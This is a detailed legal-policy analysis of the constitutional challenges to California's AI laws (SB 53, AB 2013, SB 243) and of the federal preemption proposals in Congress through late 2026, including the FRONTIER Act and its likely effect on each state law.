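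The judges treated the required disclosures very differently. Scope 1 and 2 emissions come from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. The court held that reports on these emissions are commercial speech and "function like product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The requirement probably passes intermediate scrutiny. California helped its case with studies showing that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

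Scope 3 emissions come from suppliers, customers and other third parties. The court held that reports on these emissions are not commercial speech and that the requirement to report them probably fails strict scrutiny. Companies would have to collect the numbers from others or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought the results would be too inaccurate to justify the requirement.

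SB 261 probably fails too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law makes companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and damage to their reputation, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw these predictions and judgments as value-laden opinions on a politically contested subject. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the ruling a partial victory for the business groups. The ruling is preliminary, and a larger Ninth Circuit panel or the Supreme Court could still change it.

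Most of AB 2013 resembles the Scope 1 and 2 rules because it requires a developer to disclose facts about its own past conduct, such as when it collected its data, roughly how much it has and whether it used synthetic data. xAI's best comparison with Scope 3 is the requirement to disclose who owns the datasets and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material, because those facts depend on the rights of third parties. But a developer holds the data itself, whereas a manufacturer does not hold its suppliers' emissions records. The developer also does not have to estimate anything, because AB 2013 accepts general descriptions.

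The precedents may change. LASST noted in July that an application to put the *Stolfi* ruling on hold was still pending. If the Supreme Court narrowed *Stolfi*, Bernal's order and California's main argument on appeal would both lose much of their support.

### SB 53 and the rules on compelled speech

SB 53 is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than AB 2013, because it requires some companies to publish judgments about danger as well as facts. Its challengers would probably begin by citing *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case about AB 587. That California law required large social media platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation.

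In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that parts of this duty probably violated the First Amendment (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). The Chamber had filed a brief against the law. A platform that says what it counts as disinformation is taking a position in a political argument, which the court did not regard as commercial speech. A month earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had ruled against a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. The court objected that the state was making companies give opinions on what is harmful and then act as censors.

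The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are the part of SB 53 most likely to be challenged. They involve predicting whether an AI model might help to kill more than 50 people, and experts disagree about such predictions. The state also defines catastrophic risk and lists the subjects that a company must address in its safety framework. On this view, SB 53 resembles SB 261, which tried to require similar disclosures about climate risk.

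A court that accepted this would apply strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, but California would also have to show that no less restrictive measure would work. Its opponents could point out that the leading companies published safety policies before any law required them to. In the climate case, the court suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosures instead.

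California's best reply is that SB 53 requires a company to describe its own product and tests. The result of testing whether a model can give expert help with a biological weapon is a fact, even if people disagree about what it implies. The developer does not have to forecast legislation or collect data from suppliers, and it can write that it considers the risk negligible. When the Ninth Circuit upheld the Scope 1 and 2 rules, it stressed that no company had to "endorse the State's climate-policy positions", and SB 53 does not require a company to endorse California's views on AI either.

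This reply has a weakness. Courts treat disclosures about drug prices and emissions as commercial speech because they matter to buyers or investors. But California passed SB 53 chiefly to protect the potential victims of a catastrophe, most of whom would never have used the model. The state could argue that business customers also want to know whether a model is dangerous, since a disaster could make them liable or deprive them of a product they rely on. However, that argument fits SB 53 less naturally than it fits AB 2013.

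Courts may therefore divide the act, as the Ninth Circuit divided the climate rules. The table applies the existing rulings to its main provisions.

| SB 53 requirement | Closest precedent | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts in the release report, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Probably survives |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | SB 261; *NetChoice v. Bonta* | At serious risk, though test results are safer than predictions |
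| Published safety framework | *X Corp. v. Bonta* for thresholds; Scope 1 and 2 for existing procedures | Uncertain |
| Confidential incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Ordinary reports to regulators | Probably survives |
| Whistleblower protection | Ordinary employment law | Very likely survives |

The duty to follow the framework regulates conduct, so courts would review it less strictly than the duty to publish the framework. But if a company no longer had to publish its framework, it could be difficult to know whether the company was following it.

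Evidence will matter whichever test a court applies. California had studies of emissions to support the Scope 1 and 2 rules but nothing comparable for Scope 3. SB 53 is less than a year old, and nobody can yet show that it has prevented an incident. The state would have to rely on expert testimony and on the argument that it cannot wait for a catastrophe to prove that the law works.

In the climate ruling, the court said that California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly, which would restrict speech less than SB 261. The same reasoning would favour an AI law that required safety tests over one that required companies to write about them. California chose disclosure for SB 53 after Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill. If judges strike down the disclosure requirements, the legislature's safest option under the First Amendment may be direct regulation, which the industry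 likes least.

A trade secrets claim like xAI's would be harder to bring against SB 53. Sokhansanj calls the act's provision for redactions a "safety valve", because it lets a company withhold its trade secrets.

### SB 243 and limits on what chatbots say

SB 243 raises a different First Amendment problem because it restricts speech as well as requiring it. The requirement that chatbots disclose that they are AI is safe, since the disclosure is factual and uncontroversial. But the rules against content that encourages self-harm, and against sexual content for minors, limit what a chatbot may produce.

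Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's suit over her son's suicide said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. Even if it is speech, California has a strong interest in protecting children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny in upholding a Texas law that required pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. That ruling supports the sexual content rules more than the suicide protocol, which also covers adults and does not concern obscenity.

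### The dormant Commerce Clause after the pork case

The administration's other main argument is that California's AI laws regulate the whole country. The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The state consumes about 13% of the country's pork but produces almost none of it, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers in other states. The producers estimated that compliance would add 9.2% to the cost of raising a pig.

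The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state, though they did not claim that California was favouring its own farmers. All nine justices rejected this proposed rule. Many state laws affect people elsewhere, including pollution standards and securities rules. The earlier cases the producers relied on had involved states protecting their own residents from competition.

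After *Ross*, the simplest argument against SB 53 fails, because a California law is not unconstitutional merely because it may influence a product sold in Ohio. SB 53 also does not discriminate, since it treats developers in Texas and California alike. If anything, it burdens California more, because most leading developers have their headquarters there.

The producers' second argument used the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a law that does not discriminate is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. The producers lost on this too, but the justices disagreed about why. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges have no way to weigh money against animal welfare. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan found that the producers had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh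 and Jackson would have let the claim continue.

Five justices, counting Barrett, thus thought the burden in the pork case could be substantial, and six still accepted the balancing test in cases like this. A challenger's best opening is therefore to argue that SB 53 slows the release of models the national economy relies on, and that Californians gain little because a company's documents would not stop a cyberattack or a pandemic.

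The comparison with the pork case does not favour the challenger. Farmers had to rebuild their barns, while a frontier developer has to publish documents, report incidents and keep promises that it wrote itself. These costs are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. California also claims a more important benefit than the welfare of pigs, which is a lower risk of mass deaths. If judges cannot weigh animal welfare against the price of pork, they will find it no easier to weigh that risk against a delay in releasing software.

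States would be more likely to lose under the balancing test if their laws conflicted. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. A truck could not cross both states without stopping to change its equipment. An AI developer would have a similar case if New York required it to publish something that California required it to keep secret. If the two states only required similar reports on different forms, the developer would have extra work but could comply with both laws.

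A narrower argument, that SB 53 reaches conduct with no connection to California, is probably more promising. The act's definition of a frontier developer does not mention the state. Read literally, it could cover a company that trained a model in Tennessee, used it only there and had no customers or staff in California. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court distinguished the pork law from a state law that regulates transactions with no connection to the state.

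A court could avoid the problem by assuming that the legislature meant SB 53 to regulate only companies with some link to California. Otherwise, the court could forbid the state to apply the act to a particular company without such a link. Either way, the act would still cover OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have headquarters in California.

### Colorado's AI Act and equal protection

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. There, it argued instead that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause of the 14th Amendment, which limits a state's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex.

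The argument depends on Colorado's definition of "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unintended effects on groups but exempted systems used to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A critic could say that the act pressed companies to consider race when correcting a system's results, and allowed them to consider it for purposes the state favored. Since *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions, governments have found almost any such use of race very hard to defend.

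Colorado could have answered that its act required companies only to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination that was already unlawful, and did not tell any company to sort people by race. Federal employment law has long prohibited some practices that disadvantage a group without good reason, whatever the employer intended. Justice Antonin Scalia asked in 2009 whether rules of this kind are compatible with equal protection, but the Supreme Court has never struck them down. The act's exception for diversity was harder to defend, but a court might have removed it and left the rest in place.

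Colorado replaced the act in May, before any judge had ruled on these arguments. The new law lacks the old one's safety and testing requirements. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to a law that no longer exists, so little remains of the dispute over the old act. An opponent of the new law would have to show what is wrong with its own terms.

The equal protection argument does not apply well to California's January laws. SB 53, AB 2013 and SB 243 do not mention race or sex, do not make companies adjust their models' results for different groups and contain no exception for diversity. The training data summary required by AB 2013 might show that a dataset underrepresents some group, but the law does not require the developer to do anything about it.

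A better target would be the employment regulations that California's Civil Rights Council applied to automated hiring tools in October 2025. They make employers responsible for tools that disadvantage protected groups, in some cases even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. But the federal government would still have to explain why a state rule violates the Constitution when Congress has written a similar principle into federal employment law.

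### Why the federal government has not sued California

The Justice Department may also have chosen its argument in Colorado for a procedural reason. A provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join a private lawsuit about the denial of equal protection because of race, sex or similar characteristics, if the case is of general public importance. The provision does not cover claims about speech, trade secrets or interstate commerce, which are the claims that fit California's laws. xAI's suit against AB 2013 does not involve this kind of equal protection claim.

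The department can still give a court its opinion, as it did in Minnesota in support of xAI, but the judge there refused on 4 September to block the state's nudification ban. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day.

Delay would be an even greater problem for anyone seeking an emergency order against SB 53 now. The act has applied to the large developers since January 2026. A company that has already published its framework and several risk summaries would struggle to persuade a judge that publishing another would cause immediate and irreparable harm. It could still bring an ordinary lawsuit, but that could take years.

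A suit by the federal government alone would also need a legal basis that does not depend on a company's rights. The department's July 2025 suit over California's egg rules, some of which come from the same ballot measure as the pork rules, relied on a federal egg inspection statute. Congress has passed no such statute for AI. The department would probably have to rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, where *Ross* favours the state. The First Amendment offers a stronger argument, but the developers are the most natural parties to make it, and the largest have chosen to comply with SB 53.

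## What Congress has proposed

A federal statute could override California's AI laws without raising the doubts about legal authority that have held back federal agencies. Members of Congress have proposed such statutes since May 2025, but Congress has not passed one. The House first voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing nearly all state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. By late 2026, the leading House bills would have imposed binding duties on frontier developers, and several of their sponsors wanted to let states set stricter rules.

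### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote. One clause would have barred states and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted criminal penalties, laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It put no duties on AI companies. The only accompanying provision gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems.

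The ban would have covered laws passed at any point in the decade. Newsom had not yet signed SB 53 or SB 243, so California could still have enacted both but not enforced them. AB 2013, which he had signed in 2024, would have been unenforceable from the day it took effect.

This kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban to require states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted money from BEAD, a federal broadband program. The Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on whether provisions qualify, asked for changes, and Cruz tied the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure instead. Opponents still feared that the wording put states' original BEAD money at risk.

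Cruz then negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. Their compromise of 29 June cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But an exempted law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Almost any child safety law that required a chatbot company to redesign its product could have failed that test. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day.

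Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Quinlan notes that more than 260 state legislators had opposed it by then. The margin exaggerates the strength of the opposition. Once the compromise had collapsed, the provision's supporters had little reason to vote publicly for something that would fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

### The 2025 defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it because it is so likely to become law. In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that Republican leaders were looking for a way to add a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the bill, but they had not published any wording. Trump asked Congress to put a single federal AI standard in the defence bill or pass it separately.

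Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the idea "a poison pill", meaning it could keep the whole bill from passing. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the plan had nothing to do with defence and that Senate majority leader John Thune and House speaker Mike Johnson had done little to promote it. Congress left the plan out of the bill, and Trump signed the December 2025 order instead.

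Both attempts in 2025 would have had states give up their laws before Congress had written anything to replace them. The state attorneys general objected mainly to this, and their objection shaped the 2026 bills, most of which included federal duties.

### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework of recommendations without statutory text. The White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, and from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, as well as their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. The framework sets no end date for the preemption.

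In return, the White House offered new protections, mainly for children, but nothing to replace SB 53. That law would be overridden because it regulates companies that develop models. AB 2013 would probably be overridden too, since it makes developers describe how they trained a model. It is less clear whether SB 243 would be, because it protects children but is a law about chatbots, not a general child protection law.

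Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, produced her own draft. She wanted "one federal rulebook for AI", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Her draft would impose a duty of care on AI developers and require safeguards for minors who use chatbots. It would also end Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

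A summary from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn describes duties for large frontier developers that closely resemble those in SB 53. Developers would have to write protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The draft would displace state rules on frontier developers "related to the management of catastrophic risk". That clause covers most of SB 53 but not AB 2013, which does not address catastrophic risk.

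Blackburn's draft would repeal Section 230, which would affect far more companies than AI developers and draw opposition that has little to do with AI. The draft was therefore less likely to pass and preempt state AI laws than a bill confined to frontier models.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In a joint article, they argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them.

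The preemption clause fits in one sentence. As the text in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, has it, no state may establish or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Three kinds of state law would remain:

- laws of general application, and remedies under common law
- laws on what happens when a company deploys a model or afterwards, including how people distribute and use products built on it
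- laws that help state officials carry out the powers the act itself gives them.

The preemption and the section on independent audits would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. State laws would then normally become enforceable again without a new vote in the state legislature, and the federal audits would end.

Until then, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and pay for outside audits. Licensed private organisations would assess whether each framework adequately addressed catastrophic risk. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department body, $100 million a year. The center's current appropriation is $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), also from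 Trahan's office.

State attorneys general who opted in would have received the companies' non-public reports and could have sued to enforce the federal rules. California could therefore still have punished a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but under federal law rather than SB 53.

#### What "specifically regulating" means

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and would preempt California's AB 2013. Roll Call pointed out that the draft makes no such distinction. Under either label, SB 53 would lose its force if a federal act prevented California from enforcing it. However, Congress would replace SB 53's main duties with federal ones, while dropping the public summary of training data that AB 2013 requires.

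The office defended dropping AB 2013 on the grounds that it applies to developers of every size, including start-ups and open-source projects. The office also listed part of SB 942, on labels for AI-generated media, as preempted. Federal scientists would write voluntary labelling standards in its place.

SB 243 is the difficult case. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI found that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". A court could apply the phrase only to laws that explicitly mention AI development, but Bullock thought judges would more likely look at what a law does in practice, as they have with similar federal clauses. In a 2012 case about slaughterhouses, California argued that part of its law only banned the sale of certain meat. The Supreme Court answered that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, and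 that accepting California's argument would let any state avoid the federal clause by using similar wording.

The draft's definition of development includes setting training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. On a practical reading, the draft would preempt a state law if the only realistic way to obey that law was to change one of these things. Bullock thought this made it uncertain whether state laws on children's chatbots would be preempted, since some operators might be able to comply only by retraining.

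SB 243 has a better chance than that suggests. An operator can show a reminder every three hours through its app and screen messages for signs of suicidal thoughts with separate software, without changing the model. California could argue that both take place after deployment. The argument would be weaker if such filters failed so often that only further training could keep a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

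#### Objections to the June draft

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also opposed federal preemption, calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

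Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, but he considered it the best published federal plan for frontier AI safety, largely because it let the Commerce Department write detailed rules. State agencies can seldom match the department's staff or experience.

His main concern was the laws that states had not yet passed. SB 53 was meant as a starting point, and as AI becomes more capable, states will probably want stricter laws than they could have passed in 2026. A preemption period from 2027 to 2029 would cover the years when those laws might matter most. Three years is much shorter than the moratorium's ten, but the leading models of late 2026 can do a great deal that those of 2023 could not.

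Bullock suggested what he called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects, and leave other state rules alone. He expected most AI safety groups to accept that bargain or at least stop opposing it.

### Child safety as part of the bargain

Child safety has complicated every attempt at preemption. Blackburn's compromise collapsed over it in 2025, and in June 2026 there were talks about trading preemption of state AI laws for a federal child safety law. The Obernolte-Trahan draft offered no such trade. Bullock thought it made no political sense to displace popular state child safety laws in exchange for a bill that contained nothing on the subject.

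Stan reports that Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a committee session on AI legislation planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. A strong federal child safety law might give children in other states the protections of California's SB 243. But if it barred states from setting stricter rules, it could displace California's SB 1119, which goes much further by limiting how long children may use a companion chatbot.

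Such a trade might also give parents a federal rule on chatbots while the public lost SB 53's rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. A legislator who cared about both would have no obvious way to judge whether the trade was fair.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which contains the parts of the June draft that concern frontier models. It followed seven weeks of discussions with interested groups, according to Capitol Releases. The sponsors still wanted a "uniform national standard" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026), but they narrowed the preemption considerably.

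Section 9(b) of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would forbid states to adopt or enforce any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and the incidents they report to governments. The section has no expiry date. Its sponsors thus proposed dropping the time limit in exchange for a narrower scope.

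The savings clause protects state laws that:

- apply generally and do not target AI developers
- regulate the people and companies that deploy or use AI, as long as they put no substantive duties on developers over how they develop or release models
- protect minors from harm arising from the use of AI, for instance through age checks or rules on self-harm content
- govern how state governments buy and use AI.

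#### What would happen to California's laws

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. SB 53's published frameworks, release reports and incident reports all fall within the covered areas. California might argue that these duties are not "new" because they existed before Congress acted. That argument would be hard to win, since Section 9(b) also stops states from enforcing laws and the sponsors have named SB 53 as a target. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting or defining "new".

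SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because they forbid companies to punish employees rather than requiring developer disclosures, audits or incident reports. This would matter because the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises this omission. The June draft protected whistleblowers, though Bullock found the protections weak. They covered employees who reported a breach of federal law but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

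AB 2013 fares much better under the bill than it did in June. The bill covers disclosures about how a company trained a model only where they relate to catastrophic risk. AB 2013's summary, which tells consumers whether the data included copyrighted books or personal information, does not relate to that risk. SB 243 should survive in full because the clause on minors protects its rules for children, and its suicide protocol for adults is unrelated to catastrophic risk as the bill defines it.

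The narrower wording of Section 9(b) covers disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but it does not plainly cover a state law that requires developers to run their own safety tests or forbids the release of a model that fails them. California could therefore lose the light rules in SB 53 but remain free to pass heavier ones, which the sponsors may not have intended. A developer would argue that such a law obstructs the purpose of the federal act, and a court might agree. The June draft would have prevented this dispute because it banned any law specifically regulating development.

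#### The federal duties

The bill uses SB 53's computing threshold to define a frontier developer. Further duties depend on a company's revenue and spending over the previous three years:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on each new or substantially modified model and reports critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.
- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, also publishes and follows a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. It must commission an independent audit of its compliance every year.
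- A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also retain a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Because the federal bill counts spending, it would treat a laboratory that spent $2 billion and earned $60 million over three years as a large frontier developer. SB 53 would not, because the laboratory's revenue is below $500 million a year.

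The FRONTIER Act's rules on incidents are also broader than SB 53's because they count the theft of model weights and the loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt. Each day of a continuing violation can cost a company up to $1 million, so a report filed 20 days late could cost it $20 million.

The bill would give the commerce secretary emergency powers that California's laws lack. The secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final one would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after examining the facts again. Companies that disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

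The secretary would not need a court's permission first, a large difference from the bill Anthropic circulated in October. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and, once the order was final, challenge it in a federal court in Washington. The order would normally stay in force in the meantime.

AI companies would benefit from this procedure because they would know which rules applied and would have a right to be heard. Bullock recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

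#### Weak points in the exchange

The act's timing favours developers, who would have a year after it became law to publish their federal frameworks, while Section 9 would take effect immediately. If Trump signed the act on 1 March 2027, California would lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework rules that day, but the federal ones might not apply until 1 March 2028. Congress could close the gap by keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements took effect.

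The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, some could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back in. The under secretary would also write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so their strength would depend on an official whom the commerce secretary appoints.

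Groups that often agree disagreed about the bill. Capitol Releases reports that Public Knowledge, which had opposed the federal terms for California's broadband money, supported it. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought it was better than the June draft but still objected to the preemption. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and it was still in committee in September.

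### The Senate talks of September 2026

Separate Senate talks involved Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, according to Stan, who drew on Reuters' interviews with Senate aides and others close to the discussions. The senators' draft includes a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the government blocked a model as unsafe, the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

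The senators had not published the text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether its override of state laws would cover AB 2013 and SB 243. They had not decided how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Cruz spoke mainly of biological and nuclear threats, while SB 53 also covers cyberattacks and loss of control.

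A duty of care would be stricter than SB 53, which holds a company only to its own framework, because a court could ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions. California would be giving up a set of documents in exchange for a legal standard of conduct. A supporter of SB 53 might well accept that if the standard was clear and someone enforced it.

On 16 September, at least 18 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Knowledge, wrote to Senate leaders about the negotiations. They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations. They also asked Congress to set a federal floor and not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Public Knowledge backed both the FRONTIER Act and a federal floor, which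 suggests that it considered the bill's preemption tolerable but not ideal.

### Proposals for a federal floor

Two weeks after the midterm elections, House members published two proposals that would let states exceed the federal rules. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of the FRONTIER Act that called for floor preemption. The version she had introduced four months earlier would displace SB 53 even where SB 53 was stricter than federal law. To carry out the new plan, Congress would have to replace Section 9(b)'s ban on state obligations with a clause that preserves stricter ones.

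The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs of California, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Don Beyer of Virginia outlined the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and give the government emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still asking for advice on the bill's wording, so there is no preemption clause or stated duration yet.

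Maloy's support is notable because she is a Republican from Utah, whose frontier AI bill the White House had called "unfixable" in February. She said the act would leave room "for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Jacobs and Beyer are Democrats, and a few Republicans like Maloy could matter a great deal because Trump can veto bills he dislikes.

Under a federal floor, SB 53 would remain in force wherever it is stricter than federal law. AB 2013 and SB 243 would be unaffected as long as the federal act dealt only with frontier safety. Companies would still have to follow several sets of rules, though that might be easier if states based their laws on the federal one.

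The table shows how each proposal would probably affect the three California laws, assuming California would still have passed those that did not yet exist in mid-2025.

| Proposal | Duration | SB 53 | AB 2013 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten years | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |
| Cruz-Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Five years, for states that took the new federal money | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Child safety rules exempt unless unduly burdensome |
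| White House framework, March 2026 | No end date | Displaced | Probably displaced | Uncertain |
| Blackburn's draft | No end date in the summary | Mostly displaced | Outside the catastrophic risk clause | Safe unless it conflicts with the federal chatbot rules |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years | Displaced, with federal duties in its place | Displaced | Uncertain, but likely to survive in large part |
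| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Permanent | Mostly displaced; whistleblower rules probably survive | Probably survives | Survives |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not public | Probably displaced | Unknown | Unknown |
| Floor proposals, November 2026 | Not stated | Survives where stricter | Survives | Survives |

SB 53 is at risk under every proposal except those that would only set a federal floor. The other two laws became more likely to survive as members of Congress shifted their focus from AI in general to frontier models. A company that objects mainly to AB 2013, as xAI does, would therefore benefit less from the FRONTIER Act than from the June draft.

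### Who decides whether a state law is more protective

A floor can work in two ways, and the first is for Congress to let states add requirements. Suppose a federal law gave developers 30 days to report a stolen model, and SB 53 gave them 15 days to report a theft that led to an injury. A company could obey both by reporting every theft within 30 days and the harmful ones within 15. Nobody would need to decide which law was better, and a court would intervene only if obeying both was impossible or the state law undermined the federal one.

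Alternatively, Congress could preserve only those state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. This would require comparing the laws, which is often difficult. SB 53 has stronger whistleblower rules than the FRONTIER Act, but the federal bill has higher penalties and covers more incidents. SB 53 might be judged weaker overall and be preempted entirely, whereas a provision-by-provision comparison would preserve its whistleblower rules but not its incident rules.

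Some state rules are hard to place on such a scale. Requiring developers to publish detailed test results for a model helps outside researchers find dangers, but it might also help someone misuse the model. California could call the rule more protective, while a developer could argue in good faith that it is less protective.

Congress could give the decision to an agency, as it did for real-estate settlements and telephone billing. The natural choice for frontier AI would be the Commerce Department, which would administer most of the federal duties in the Obernolte-Trahan bills and would have the technical staff to compare the laws. But Trump also ordered the department to list onerous state AI laws, and California would be unlikely to expect it to read SB 53 neutrally under this administration.

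If the statute did not say who decides which state laws it overrides, judges would decide, one lawsuit at a time. A developer could refuse to follow SB 53 and argue, when California sued, that federal law had displaced it. The state could not be sure of its powers until an appeals court ruled, perhaps years later. With *Chevron* deference gone, judges would not have to accept an agency's opinion unless Congress had clearly given the agency the power to decide.

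A third possibility is to let each state decide whether the federal standard is strict enough, as SB 53 lets a California office do for incident reports. States would like this arrangement, but Congress is unlikely to let all 50 judge whether their own laws should remain in force. The announcement of the SAFE AI Act does not specify who would compare the state and federal standards. A clause allowing states to add any requirement that a company could meet alongside the federal ones would avoid most of the difficulty.

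### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January and will chair the committees that decide which bills advance, including the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now leads. Bills that have not passed by the end of the current Congress lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Smith expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but says they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

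A light federal ceiling like the one the White House wanted in March has little chance in that Congress. Democratic leaders would have to bring it to a vote, and many of their members campaigned for stricter rules. A strict floor has better prospects in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

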